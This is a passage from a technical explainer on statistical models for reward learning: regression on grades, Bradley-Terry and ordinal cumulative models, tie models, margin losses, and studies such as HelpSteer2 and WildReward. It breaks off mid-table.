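The best argument for regression is that it has worked about as well as its main rival. HelpSteer2 made a fair comparison possible, because raters gave the same answers both grades and graded comparisons. Wang and colleagues used the grades to train regression models and the comparisons to train Bradley-Terry models, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. These are the overall scores on RewardBench:

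| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring the strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7 |
| The weighted Bradley-Terry loss, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them on a test of 2,985 tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between grades and comparisons matters less than using all the information in the labels. The plain Bradley-Terry model, which discards the strength of each preference, scores lower.

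Combining the two kinds of data gave the best results. After a further step that extrapolated the change in the model's weights, the score reached 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the leaderboard in October 2024. Turning grades into comparisons did not replace the need to collect both, since Bradley-Terry models trained on differences between grades did relatively poorly in early experiments.

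These scores are somewhat reassuring about the top of the scale, though they can't show that the grades are evenly spaced. One category tests whether the model can tell great answers from good ones, which should be difficult if the mean grade flattens too much near its maximum. The helpfulness regression scored 84.2 in that category, against 83.5 for the weighted Bradley-Terry model.

Regression also gives rewards that people can interpret. Its predictions usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful". The final Bradley-Terry model's rewards ran from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer who wants to keep only training examples above a fixed standard can therefore set a cut-off with the regression model, while Bradley-Terry rewards support only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues describe the regression scores as well calibrated,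 but staying within the range is a weak form of calibration, because a model could do so while predicting 3 for answers whose grades average 2.

Newer work has compared ordinal models with methods other than regression on single grades. In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues trained ordinal models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 comparisons, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their only baselines were variants of Bradley-Terry and soft labels. Some researchers still use the mean as a read-out when they don't train with squared error, as Chen and colleagues did with their probabilistic model.

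### Five-point ratings and pairwise choices in translation

An older argument for comparisons is that people find it easier to choose between two things than to score one. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and another fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could choose "no preference". Some items appeared twice to check whether each rater was consistent.

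Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Different raters agreed about equally in the two tasks, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when choosing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance.

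Ratings had the practical advantage that Kreutzer and colleagues could correct for some students using higher or lower parts of the scale than others. They subtracted each rater's mean and divided by the rater's standard deviation, which raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51, while a similar filter on the choices left five raters with an agreement of 0.39. The correction for scale use is itself cardinal, because it treats each rater's grades as evenly spaced.

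They then trained a regression model on the ratings and a Bradley-Terry model on the choices, and used each as the reward for improving a translation system. On held-out translations, the regression model's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.22 with an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.13 for Bradley-Terry. Training raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the regression reward and to 27.8 with the Bradley-Terry reward.

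Kreutzer and colleagues take this as evidence that more reliable feedback makes a better reward. Their control experiment suggests another explanation. When they replaced the students' judgements with automatic quality scores, which contain no human inconsistency, regression still had the higher correlation (0.26 against 0.13) and BLEU (28.2 against 27.8). Regression's advantage may therefore come mostly from the format, because 800 separate numbers carry more information than 400 choices. Both reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which made up about 80% of the examples processed in training, so the human labels had only a modest influence.

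Numerical ratings do not always help. In an earlier project with an online shop, 148,000 ratings of translated product titles on a five-star scale failed to improve a translation system, and the researchers blamed unreliable ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) revisits these results and notes that researchers working on summarisation had promoted pairwise preferences without evaluating the reliability of those preferences.

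HelpSteer2-Preference has since reported such figures for chatbot answers, using Cohen's kappa, a related measure of agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw graded comparisons and 0.88 after the team discarded outlying labels and low-agreement pairs, compared with 0.79 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness grades. Much of that rise follows automatically from removing disagreement. Still, the advantage of ratings in the translation result doesn't seem to hold generally. In both projects, selecting raters and labels carefully made a larger difference than the format.

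### When regression is a harmless approximation

The choice of codes can't affect how answers A and B rank if A is at least as likely as B to get a grade above 1, above 2, and so on for every cut in the scale, a condition statisticians call *stochastic dominance*. Every term in the formula for A's mean grade is then at least as large as the matching term in B's, whatever positive sizes the steps have. If B leads at even one cut, a developer can put B ahead by making that step large enough.

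Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that comparing averages makes sense only when one distribution dominates the other. In their invented example, 40 of 100 Marines say they are never sad and 30 say they are always sad, compared with 5 and 20 of 100 students. The students' mean sadness is higher, at 3.62 against 2.75, but more Marines than students choose each extreme. Schnuerch and colleagues make the same objection to tests that use only ranks. It also applies to the latent mean in an ordered probit model, so fitting an ordinal model doesn't settle which of two such groups is higher. Policies A and B in the inversion above have the same problem, since neither distribution dominates the other.

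Dominance holds if raters use the same thresholds for all answers and their judgements vary by the same amount for each answer. A higher latent reward then makes a grade more likely to exceed any given threshold, so the mean grade increases with the latent reward. With enough data, regression ranks the answers correctly even if the grades are unevenly spaced. A correct ranking is enough for a developer who generates 30 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

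A developer who uses the size of the rewards to measure latent quality needs the predicted grade to rise linearly with it. With evenly spaced thresholds and a standard deviation of 1, the mean grade rises by 0.93 when the latent reward goes from 2 to 3, and by the same amount from 3 to 4. Regression is therefore close to a linear measure of latent quality in the middle of the scale, but not near the ends or when the thresholds are uneven. If the developer's goal is the average grade itself, regression is exactly right.

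A simple way to find pairs of answers whose order depends on the spacing between grades is to change the code of the top grade from 5 to 6, retrain, and see which pairs switch order. A classifier trained on the same grades allows a similar check without retraining, because the developer can compare its predicted grade distributions directly. Three or four grades per answer are too few to compare the raw distributions of single answers, but they can be enough to compare groups of answers, such as those from two policies.

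A mean grade also leaves little room to separate good from excellent when many ratings are already at the maximum. For the other 34 films in his data, Kruschke summarised 283,605 ratings as a typical set of 32, of which 22 were 5s. As a policy improves, more of its answers will reach the top grade, so a regression model that was harmless early in training can become a poor guide later, even if the raters and their instructions stay the same.

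## Grades as intervals of a hidden quantity

The mean grade flattens near the top of the scale because there is a highest grade, but the latent reward in a cumulative model has no upper limit.

### The latent reward, the error and the thresholds

Suppose an answer has latent reward r. A rater forms an impression of it equal to r plus a random error, which covers everything that makes one reading differ from another, such as haste, mood or taste. The K grades are separated by K − 1 thresholds, τ_1 to τ_(K−1), in increasing order. The rater gives grade k if the impression lies above τ_(k−1) and no higher than τ_k, where τ_0 = −∞ and τ_K = ∞ so that the lowest and highest grades are open-ended.

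The impression is at or below τ_k exactly when the error is at or below τ_k − r. If F(t) is the probability that the error is at most t, then

P(grade ≤ k) = F(τ_k − r)

P(grade = k) = F(τ_k − r) − F(τ_(k−1) − r)

The *ordered logit* model uses the logistic function, F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), also written σ(t). The *ordered probit* model uses the cumulative normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under the logit model's proportional odds assumption, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of scoring above each grade from 1 to 4 by the same factor, about 2.7.

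Fumiko Samejima published a version of the model for test questions in 1969, with a pupil's ability as the hidden quantity and separate thresholds for each question. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (Kosmidis, 2012) credits the general regression form to Peter McCullagh's 1980 paper. In that form, the hidden quantity is a weighted sum of measured features. A reward model replaces this sum with the output of a language model.

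Take an ordered logit model with thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 3. The formulas give these probabilities:

| Latent reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.107 | 0.440 | 0.302 | 0.076 | 3.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.302 | 0.440 | 0.182 | 3.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.153 | 0.818 | 4.78 |
| 5.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.065 | 0.924 | 4.91 |

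Under the logit model, raising the latent reward from 0.5 to 1.5 lifts the mean grade by 0.50, but raising it from 4.5 to 5.5 lifts the mean grade by only 0.13. A probit model with the same thresholds gives 0.51 and 0.06. With the logit model, a policy trained on the mean grade would gain about a quarter as much from the second improvement as from the first, while one trained on the latent reward would gain the same from both.

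The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the thresholds from the proportions of grades. In the earlier example of ten raters, 10% of grades were at or below 2, 30% at or below 3 and 70% at or below 4. Under the logit model, the matching thresholds are 2.20 below the answer's reward, 0.85 below it and 0.85 above it. The interval for grade 4 is therefore about 1.26 times as wide as that for grade 3. Under the probit model the ratio is 1.39, so the estimated spacing depends partly on the error distribution the developer assumes.

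For any single answer, some set of thresholds will fit its grades perfectly. The model makes testable predictions only because all answers share the same thresholds.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood. For an answer with grade y, the loss is

−log[F(τ_y − r) − F(τ_(y−1) − r)]

To see how one grade moves the reward in the logit model, write A for σ(τ_y − r) and B for σ(τ_(y−1) − r). The derivative of A with respect to r is −A(1 − A), and likewise for B. The derivative of log(A − B) is therefore [B(1 − B) − A(1 − A)] / (A − B), which simplifies to A + B − 1. Since B is the predicted chance of a lower grade than y and 1 − A is the predicted chance of a higher one,

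push on r = P(lower grade) − P(higher grade)

If the reward is 0.5 and the rater gives a 3, the push is 0.18 − 0.38 = −0.20, so training lowers the reward slightly. If the rater gives a 4, the push is about 0.55. For a middle grade, the push is zero when the reward is at the midpoint of the grade's interval, which is 2 for a grade of 4.

The highest and lowest grades each push the reward in only one direction. No grade is higher than 5, so the upward push from a 5 equals the predicted chance of a lower grade. This is 0.92 at a reward of 0.5 and 0.18 at 4.5, and it never reaches zero. A grade of 1 always pushes the reward down because no grade is lower.

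The logit and probit models differ most when a grade is far from what the model predicts. In the logit model, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the predicted reward can't exceed 1 in size, but in the probit model it grows roughly in proportion to the reward's distance from the grade's interval. A rater who reads the scale upside down therefore distorts the learned rewards more in the probit model, which is a reason to prefer the logit model for crowdsourced grades.

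Training also moves the thresholds. An example graded 4 lowers the threshold below that grade and raises the one above it, which widens the interval for 4. To keep the thresholds in order, Afsharrad and colleagues write each one as the previous threshold plus the exponential of a free parameter, since an exponential is always positive. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for the thresholds and 0.000001 for the language model. Updating the thresholds less often than the model gave no clear benefit once they had tuned the other settings.

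Kosmidis notes that the log-likelihood is concave for both error distributions when the features are fixed, as in ordinary regression, so any local maximum is also a global one. A developer who also trains the body of the language model loses that guarantee. Unused grades cause a different problem. If no rater gives a 3, the best estimates of the two thresholds around it coincide, and if no rater gives a 1, the estimate of the lowest threshold goes to minus infinity.

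### Where zero and the unit come from

The formulas contain only differences between thresholds and rewards, so adding 10 to every reward and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The location of zero is therefore a convention. A developer can set one threshold to zero, make the average reward zero, or leave the constant out of the reward model's last layer.

The constant added to the rewards must be the same for every prompt, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, because all prompts share the thresholds. Shifting the rewards for one prompt alone would change its predicted grades. A reward of 2 therefore implies the same chance of each grade for any prompt, though not necessarily the same quality.

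The spread of the errors sets the unit of the reward scale. If the errors had standard deviation s, the formula would be F((τ_k − r) / s), and doubling the rewards, the thresholds and s together would leave its value unchanged. Grades alone therefore determine only the spread of the rewards relative to the spread of the errors. The usual solution is to fix s at 1 for the probit model and about 1.81 for the logit model, so logit rewards for the same grades come out larger, usually by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Kruschke's model of film ratings instead fixes two thresholds and estimates the standard deviation.

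Suppose a company retrains its raters and halves the spread of their errors. The fitted rewards and thresholds are now twice as far apart, even though the answers are no better or worse. Unless the company standardises the rewards or doubles the penalty weight β, the next policy will drift further from its starting point.

Ratios of distances don't depend on either convention. In the example above, the interval for grade 3 is twice as wide as the interval for grade 2, however the developer shifts or stretches the scale. The ordinal model can therefore estimate the relative spacing that regression assumes, as long as the errors have the same shape and spread for every answer.

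### Rewards that grow without limit

Even when the spread of the errors is fixed, the loss may have no minimum at any finite scale. This happens when a reward model places every training answer strictly inside the interval for its grade, so that τ_y − r is positive and τ_(y−1) − r is negative. If all the rewards and thresholds are multiplied by a number c greater than 1, then as c grows, F(c(τ_y − r)) rises towards 1 and F(c(τ_(y−1) − r)) falls towards 0. Their difference, which is the probability of the observed grade, approaches 1, so every increase in c lowers the loss.

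For an answer with reward 2 and a grade of 4, the numbers are as follows:

| c | Reward | Interval for grade 4 | P(grade 4) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.462 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 to 6 | 0.762 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 to 15 | 0.987 | 0.01 |

Stretching the scale is the same as shrinking the errors, so raters appear almost perfectly consistent in the fitted model. A misplaced answer counteracts this because its loss grows as the scale stretches. If the answer at 2 had a grade of 3 instead, stretching the scale by a factor of 5 would raise its loss from 1.5 to 5.0. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the result for graded comparisons, and the same algebra applies to grades of single answers.

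This problem is a special case of what statisticians call *separation*. Kosmidis gives an example with 72 ratings of the bitterness of wine. No judge gave the lowest grade to wine from grapes crushed warm, and none gave the highest to wine from grapes crushed cold. In a model with a separate temperature effect at each threshold, the estimated effect at the lowest threshold was 25.1, with a standard error of more than 112,000. The best estimate is actually infinite, but the software reported convergence. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) describes a similar breakdown in a survey of 300 people in Austria about sharing health data with their insurer.

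*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) gives an exact condition for a finite solution. Each observed grade corresponds to an interval for the error, from τ_(y−1) − r to τ_y − r. A finite solution exists if and only if every change in the parameters that affects the predictions would move at least one end of these intervals inward. Linear programming can check this condition when the features are fixed.

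Their condition also shows which disagreements between raters can fix the scale when a model is flexible enough to give each answer any reward. If two raters give the same answer a 3 and a 4, the model can place it near the threshold between those grades and still stretch both intervals. If they give it a 3 and a 5, the interval for grade 4 can't keep growing, because the answer would end up far from the interval for at least one of its two grades. A developer who averages the raters' grades into one label before training loses this evidence.

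### What a penalty on the thresholds does

When Afsharrad and colleagues trained a Llama model on HelpSteer3 comparisons, the thresholds and rewards kept moving outwards throughout training. They stopped this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they moved in jumps between stable phases before settling, and the team avoided using model versions saved during the jumps. Values of λ below 0.1 led to instability, while values above 10 constrained the thresholds too tightly.

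The penalty's strength, λ, sets the scale of the hidden quantity. Suppose there are three grades with thresholds at −t and t, and the model places every middle-grade answer at 0 and all other answers far outside the thresholds. The average loss for the middle grade is −log[σ(t) − σ(−t)], which keeps falling as t grows. With the penalty 2λt² added, the total is smallest at t = 0.49 for λ = 1, at 1.37 for λ = 0.1 and at 2.86 for λ = 0.01, even though the grades are identical in all three cases.

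For single grades, the penalty also fixes the location. If the reward model has a free constant, the penalty is smallest when the thresholds average zero, so thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 3 would all move down by 0.25.

The penalty doesn't guarantee a finite solution for the end grades if the model can move each reward freely, although Afsharrad and colleagues say it does. The logit loss for a grade of 5 is log(1 + e^(τ_4 − r)), which keeps falling as r rises even when τ_4 is fixed. The rewards did stay stable in their runs, at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred training answers and −4 to −2 for rejected ones, probably because the gradient from an end grade shrinks quickly once the reward is well past the last threshold. A penalty on the rewards themselves would give a firmer guarantee.

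Kosmidis objects more generally to penalties of this kind because their effect depends on how the analyst writes the parameters. A penalty on the thresholds gives a different answer from a penalty on the gaps between them, and nothing about grades makes one the better choice. He prefers a correction that slightly adjusts the count of each grade, by an amount that depends on the current estimates. This correction gave finite estimates in all his tests. But it requires a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so it isn't practical for a whole language model. A developer could still use it on a small final layer with the rest of the model frozen.

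### Above the top threshold

The latent reward has no ceiling, but the grades contain little information about how far above the top threshold an answer lies. Suppose the top threshold is 3 and three raters independently give an answer a 5. The chance of this is 0.13 if the reward is 3, 0.55 if it is 4.5, 0.79 if it is 5.5 and 0.99 if it is 9. The three grades are good evidence that the reward isn't below 3, but they barely distinguish 5.5 from 9.

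Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a quantity. By this measure, one grade for an answer at 0.5 is as informative in this example as about four grades for an answer at 5.5 or about 120 for an answer at 9.

A fitted reward model still gives different rewards to answers in this region by extrapolating from features that separated lower grades. If more detailed answers tended to get a 4 rather than a 3, and a 5 rather than a 4, the model may give an extremely detailed answer a reward of 9, even though no rater has shown that the extra detail helps. The mean grade is almost flat here, so a policy trained on it gains little by pushing the latent reward higher. The latent reward itself keeps its full slope, which is useful only if the extrapolation is right.

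Collecting more grades on the same scale is an inefficient way to fix this. Adding a top grade that is harder to earn, or asking raters to compare the best answers directly, would create a new threshold among those answers.

### Sequential and adjacent-category models

Two other models also use the order of the grades without assigning them numbers. Sablica and colleagues define both in general form, and a reward model would use the versions below.

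In the *sequential model*, the rater climbs the scale one step at a time, first deciding whether the answer deserves more than a 1, then whether it deserves more than a 2, and stopping at the first "no". An answer that reaches grade k stops there with probability F(τ_k − r), with a fresh error at each step. This suits grades that record stages, such as whether code runs, then whether it passes its tests, then whether it is also easy to read. The thresholds don't have to increase, and they have a different meaning from those of the cumulative model. With the same four threshold values as before and a reward of 0.5, the chance of a 5 is 0.022 rather than 0.076, because the answer has to pass all four steps.

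The *adjacent-category model* compares neighbouring grades:

P(grade k + 1) / P(grade k) = e^(r − a_k)

One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a 4 over a 3 by about 2.7, and the odds of a 5 over a 3 by about 7.4. The model is Anderson's stereotype model with evenly spaced positions for the grades, so in one sense it assumes equal spacing again.

The cumulative model has a practical advantage over the adjacent-category and sequential models because it still holds after grades are merged. If a developer merges grades 4 and 5, the threshold between them disappears and the formulas for the other thresholds still hold with the same rewards. In the adjacent-category model, the merged grades no longer follow the model's formula. The same is true in the sequential model when the merged grades are in the middle or at the bottom of the scale.

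### The all-threshold loss

Developers can also keep the latent reward and thresholds but replace the likelihood. The *all-threshold loss*, which Afsharrad and colleagues take from a 2005 paper by Jason Rennie and Nathan Srebro, treats one grade as K − 1 yes-or-no labels. A 4 on a five-point scale means that the reward should be above the first three thresholds and below the fourth. The loss adds up a logistic penalty for each:

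sum over k < y of −log σ(r − τ_k) + sum over k ≥ y of −log σ(τ_k − r)

This is easier to compute than the likelihood, which requires subtracting two numbers that can be nearly equal. But it isn't the likelihood of a single grade, because it counts the K − 1 labels as separate evidence when they all come from one judgement.

Differentiating the loss gives a simple result. The push on the reward is

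y − [1 + σ(r − τ_1) + … + σ(r − τ_(K−1))]

The term in brackets is the model's mean grade, so the push is the observed grade minus the predicted mean. If an answer has many grades and the model can fit its reward freely, training stops changing the reward when the predicted mean equals the actual mean. The predicted mean always rises with r, so the all-threshold loss ranks answers by their mean grade, as squared-error regression does.

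The likelihood doesn't have this property, and the difference can reverse a ranking. Take the two answers from the discussion of read-outs. Answer A gets a 1 from 40% of raters and a 5 from 60%, while answer B gets mostly 4s. With the thresholds fixed at −2, −1, 1 and 3, the best rewards are:

| Answer | Mean grade | Reward from the likelihood | Reward from the all-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
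| A | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Under the likelihood, the gradient on the reward from a very surprising grade is at most 1 in size, so the grades of 1 do little to keep A's reward down. Under the all-threshold loss, the gradient from a grade of 1 can be almost four times as large. Neither of the resulting rewards describes a divisive answer like A well. Both losses use the same latent reward and thresholds, but the developer's choice between them determines whether the policy learns to write answers like A or like B.

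### OrdRec and star ratings

Companies that recommend films and music had large collections of grades long before chatbots. In 2011, Yehuda Koren and Joe Sill presented OrdRec, an ordinal model for such grades, at the ACM RecSys conference, where the paper won the best paper award. According to its abstract, the method can wrap around most recommendation algorithms. Koren and Sill demonstrated it with matrix factorisation, which predicts a person's taste for an item from one short list of numbers for the person and another for the item, and tested it on data from Netflix and Yahoo! Music.

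Koren and Sill preferred an ordinal model because people have different internal scales, so one user's four stars may be another's five, and because some feedback has an order but no obvious number. OrdRec predicts a full distribution of ratings for each user and item, which they used to estimate the confidence of each prediction. They report that these estimates were more accurate than earlier ones. Recommenders have an advantage over reward models because their data links each rating to a user and often includes many ratings from the same person. Reward models often learn from pooled grades by unidentified people. Gouvert, Oberlin and Févotte later developed another ordinal method in *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020).

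### WildReward

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply an ordinal loss to single chatbot answers. They took ordinary users' conversations from the public dataset WildChat and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b grade each answer by judging, from the user's next message, how satisfied the user was. The possible grades were explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

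Clear feedback was rare. In an initial sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Peng and colleagues recovered about 12,000 more positive examples from neutral messages that were close to positive ones in the same conversation. They then dropped the remaining neutral examples and numbered the other four categories from 1 to 4. The final dataset has about 186,000 answers.

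The loss is a sum of three yes-or-no terms, one for each cut in the scale:

−sum over k = 1 to 3 of [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))]

Here 1(y > k) is 1 if the grade is above k and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

THU-KEG's *WildReward 4B*, the page for the smaller released model, calls the training "CORAL-like". In CORAL, all the outputs share one latent reward and differ only in their thresholds, which gives the all-threshold loss. If the outputs had separate weights, the model could predict a higher chance of a grade above 3 than of a grade above 2, and there would be no single latent reward. The page also describes a five-level scale, while the paper uses four levels.

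In either case, the read-out is the mean grade, which assumes equal intervals between grades. Peng and colleagues say their method avoids this assumption, which is true of the loss but not of the read-out. The assumption is especially doubtful between grades 2 and 3, because the neutral category used to lie between them.

Peng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight existing reward models. The table gives the larger model's accuracy and the best result among the other eight:

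| Benchmark | WildReward 8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward did best on the two tests that depend most on judging an answer's correctness rather than its style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long, wrong answers. The result is impressive for a model trained without any human-labelled preference pairs, but the experiment doesn't show how much the ordinal loss contributed, because they didn't train a regression model or a classifier on the same grades, and the eight models it was compared with had different training data.

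Other experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that the data mattered a great deal. They used gpt-oss-120b to find 572 cases in which users had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. Without those corrections, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive requests, where it should prefer refusals, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests, where it should prefer helpful answers. Drawing the same number of examples from ten times as many users also improved the results.

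WildReward was better than reward models trained on pairs at giving rewards that can be compared across prompts. The test used 948 answers to different prompts and measured how often an answer with positive feedback got a higher reward than one with negative feedback. This fits the earlier point that grades give all prompts the same zero. But WildReward had an advantage because the test labels came from the same process as its training labels, though two of the researchers also checked the test labels manually.

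Calibration also looked good. After Peng and colleagues fitted a curve that turned differences in reward into probabilities, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the rival model ArmoRM. Larger differences in reward therefore went with more reliable choices, but this test didn't check the predicted probabilities of the grades themselves.

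They also used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of the answer with the highest reward relative to the one with the lowest. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the answers. The gain is good evidence that WildReward ranks answers usefully, but it provides no evidence about the spacing of the rewards, because this training method uses only which answers ranked first and last.

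## Graded comparisons of two answers

A rater who calls one answer "slightly better" than another is grading the difference between their latent rewards. Let d be the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. The cumulative model still works if its thresholds divide the range of d instead of the range of a single reward. A large positive d makes "A is much better" likely, a d near zero makes ties and weak preferences likely, and a large negative d makes "B is much better" likely.

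Graded comparisons don't measure how good either answer is on its own. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that two people can give identical comparisons even though one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. Finer labels don't change this, so the zero point of the reward scale remains arbitrary for each prompt, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

### Models for ties

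The simplest graded comparison has three labels: A is better, B is better, or neither is better. Statisticians proposed two main ways to add the third label to the Bradley-Terry model, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains the reasoning behind both.

Rao and Kupper (1967) argued that some judges can't perceive small differences. They added a threshold η that the perceived difference must exceed before a judge states a preference:

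P(A preferred) = σ(d − η)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − η)

The remaining probability is that of a tie. This is the ordered logit model with thresholds at −η and η, and it becomes the Bradley-Terry model when η = 0.

Davidson (1970) started from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to depend only on the worth of A and B, however common ties are. In his model, the probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio

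e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. The table uses η = 0.5 and ν = 0.65, which give the same share of ties when the answers are equally good:

| d | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.62, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.57, 0.22, 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.12, 0.04 |

At d = 1, Davidson's model predicts 2.7 wins for A per win for B, as Bradley–Terry does, while the Rao–Kupper model predicts 3.4. At d = 3, Davidson's model predicts more than twice as many ties as the Rao–Kupper model.

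A cruder method counts each tie as half a win for each side. Earlier chatbot rankings did this, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The method has some support from Davidson's model, which produces the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie when every pair has the same number of comparisons (*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, 2014).

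Cattelan's main example suggests that the choice between counting ties as half-wins and modelling them often matters little for the ranking. In a survey, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities in pairs and were allowed to state no preference. Counting ties as half-wins put London at 0.98 and Paris at 0.56 on a scale where Stockholm was 0. A cumulative probit model with a tie threshold gave 1.00 and 0.57. With its fitted threshold of 0.153, the model also predicts how often students will have no preference, which is about 12% of the time for two equally attractive universities. Between London and Paris, it predicts that 61% of students will prefer London, 28% will prefer Paris and 11% will have no preference. The actual shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

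With three labels, symmetry puts the tie halfway between the two wins, so the spacing between labels only becomes an issue when raters can also say how much better an answer is.

### Agresti's model for graded preferences

Alan Agresti extended these models to any number of ordered labels in 1992. His cumulative version is the model for single grades with d in place of the latent reward:

P(label ≤ k) = F(τ_k − d)

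Swapping the two answers should only reverse the label's sign, so the thresholds come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. A seven-label scale from −3 to +3 therefore has three free thresholds instead of six.

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, positive labels favour A, and d = 2. The ordered logit model then predicts:

| Label | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
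| Probability | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.354 | 0.269 |

In this example, "slightly better" covers one unit of difference in reward and "better" covers one and a half. Training estimates these widths from the labels.

The symmetry assumption can fail if raters favour an answer because of its position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may have favoured the answer they read last. Symmetric thresholds are fine if the second answers were better, because the rewards can reflect the difference in quality, but they can't account for position bias when the reward model scores each answer separately, without its position as an input. Adding one constant to d would correct a uniform bias, just as a constant in sports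 models accounts for home advantage.

Agresti also proposed an adjacent-category version, which becomes Davidson's model with three labels. Cattelan finds it easier to interpret because its odds compare two specific labels. But, as with single grades, it spaces the labels evenly.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Most reward-model developers who use the strength of a preference have instead kept the Bradley-Terry loss and added a number chosen by hand for each label. If d is now the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, the three common versions are:

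- margin: −log σ(d − m)
- scaling: −m log σ(d)
- soft label: −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Meta introduced the margin for Llama 2, NVIDIA the scaling for HelpSteer2-Preference, and Apple the soft label in its 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. These are the numbers they used, with the larger of the two sets of margins that Meta tried:

| Label | Margin m | Weight m | Soft label p | d that minimises the soft-label loss |
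|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly or much better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | not used | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The margin loss is closely related to the cumulative model. In the ordered logit model, σ(d − m) is the chance that the label falls above a threshold at m. Minimising the margin loss for "slightly better" therefore maximises the chance that the label is *at least* "slightly better", with thresholds fixed at equal intervals. The loss keeps falling as d grows, even far beyond the point where raters would have said "much better".

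Under scaling, one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. Suppose one rater says A is much better and two say B is slightly better. The total weight is 3 for A and 2 for B, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, and A gets the higher reward although most raters preferred B. That may be the right result, but it depends on the 3-to-1 ratio.

The soft label p sets an exact target for the difference in reward d, because the loss is smallest when σ(d) = p. With Apple's values of p, the target rises 1.9 times as much from "better" to "significantly better" as from "slightly better" to "better". Training reduces any difference that is already above its target.

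The next table shows how each loss would change d when d is 2. A positive number means the gap between the two rewards widens, and a negative number means it narrows. The cumulative model uses the thresholds from the example above.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|
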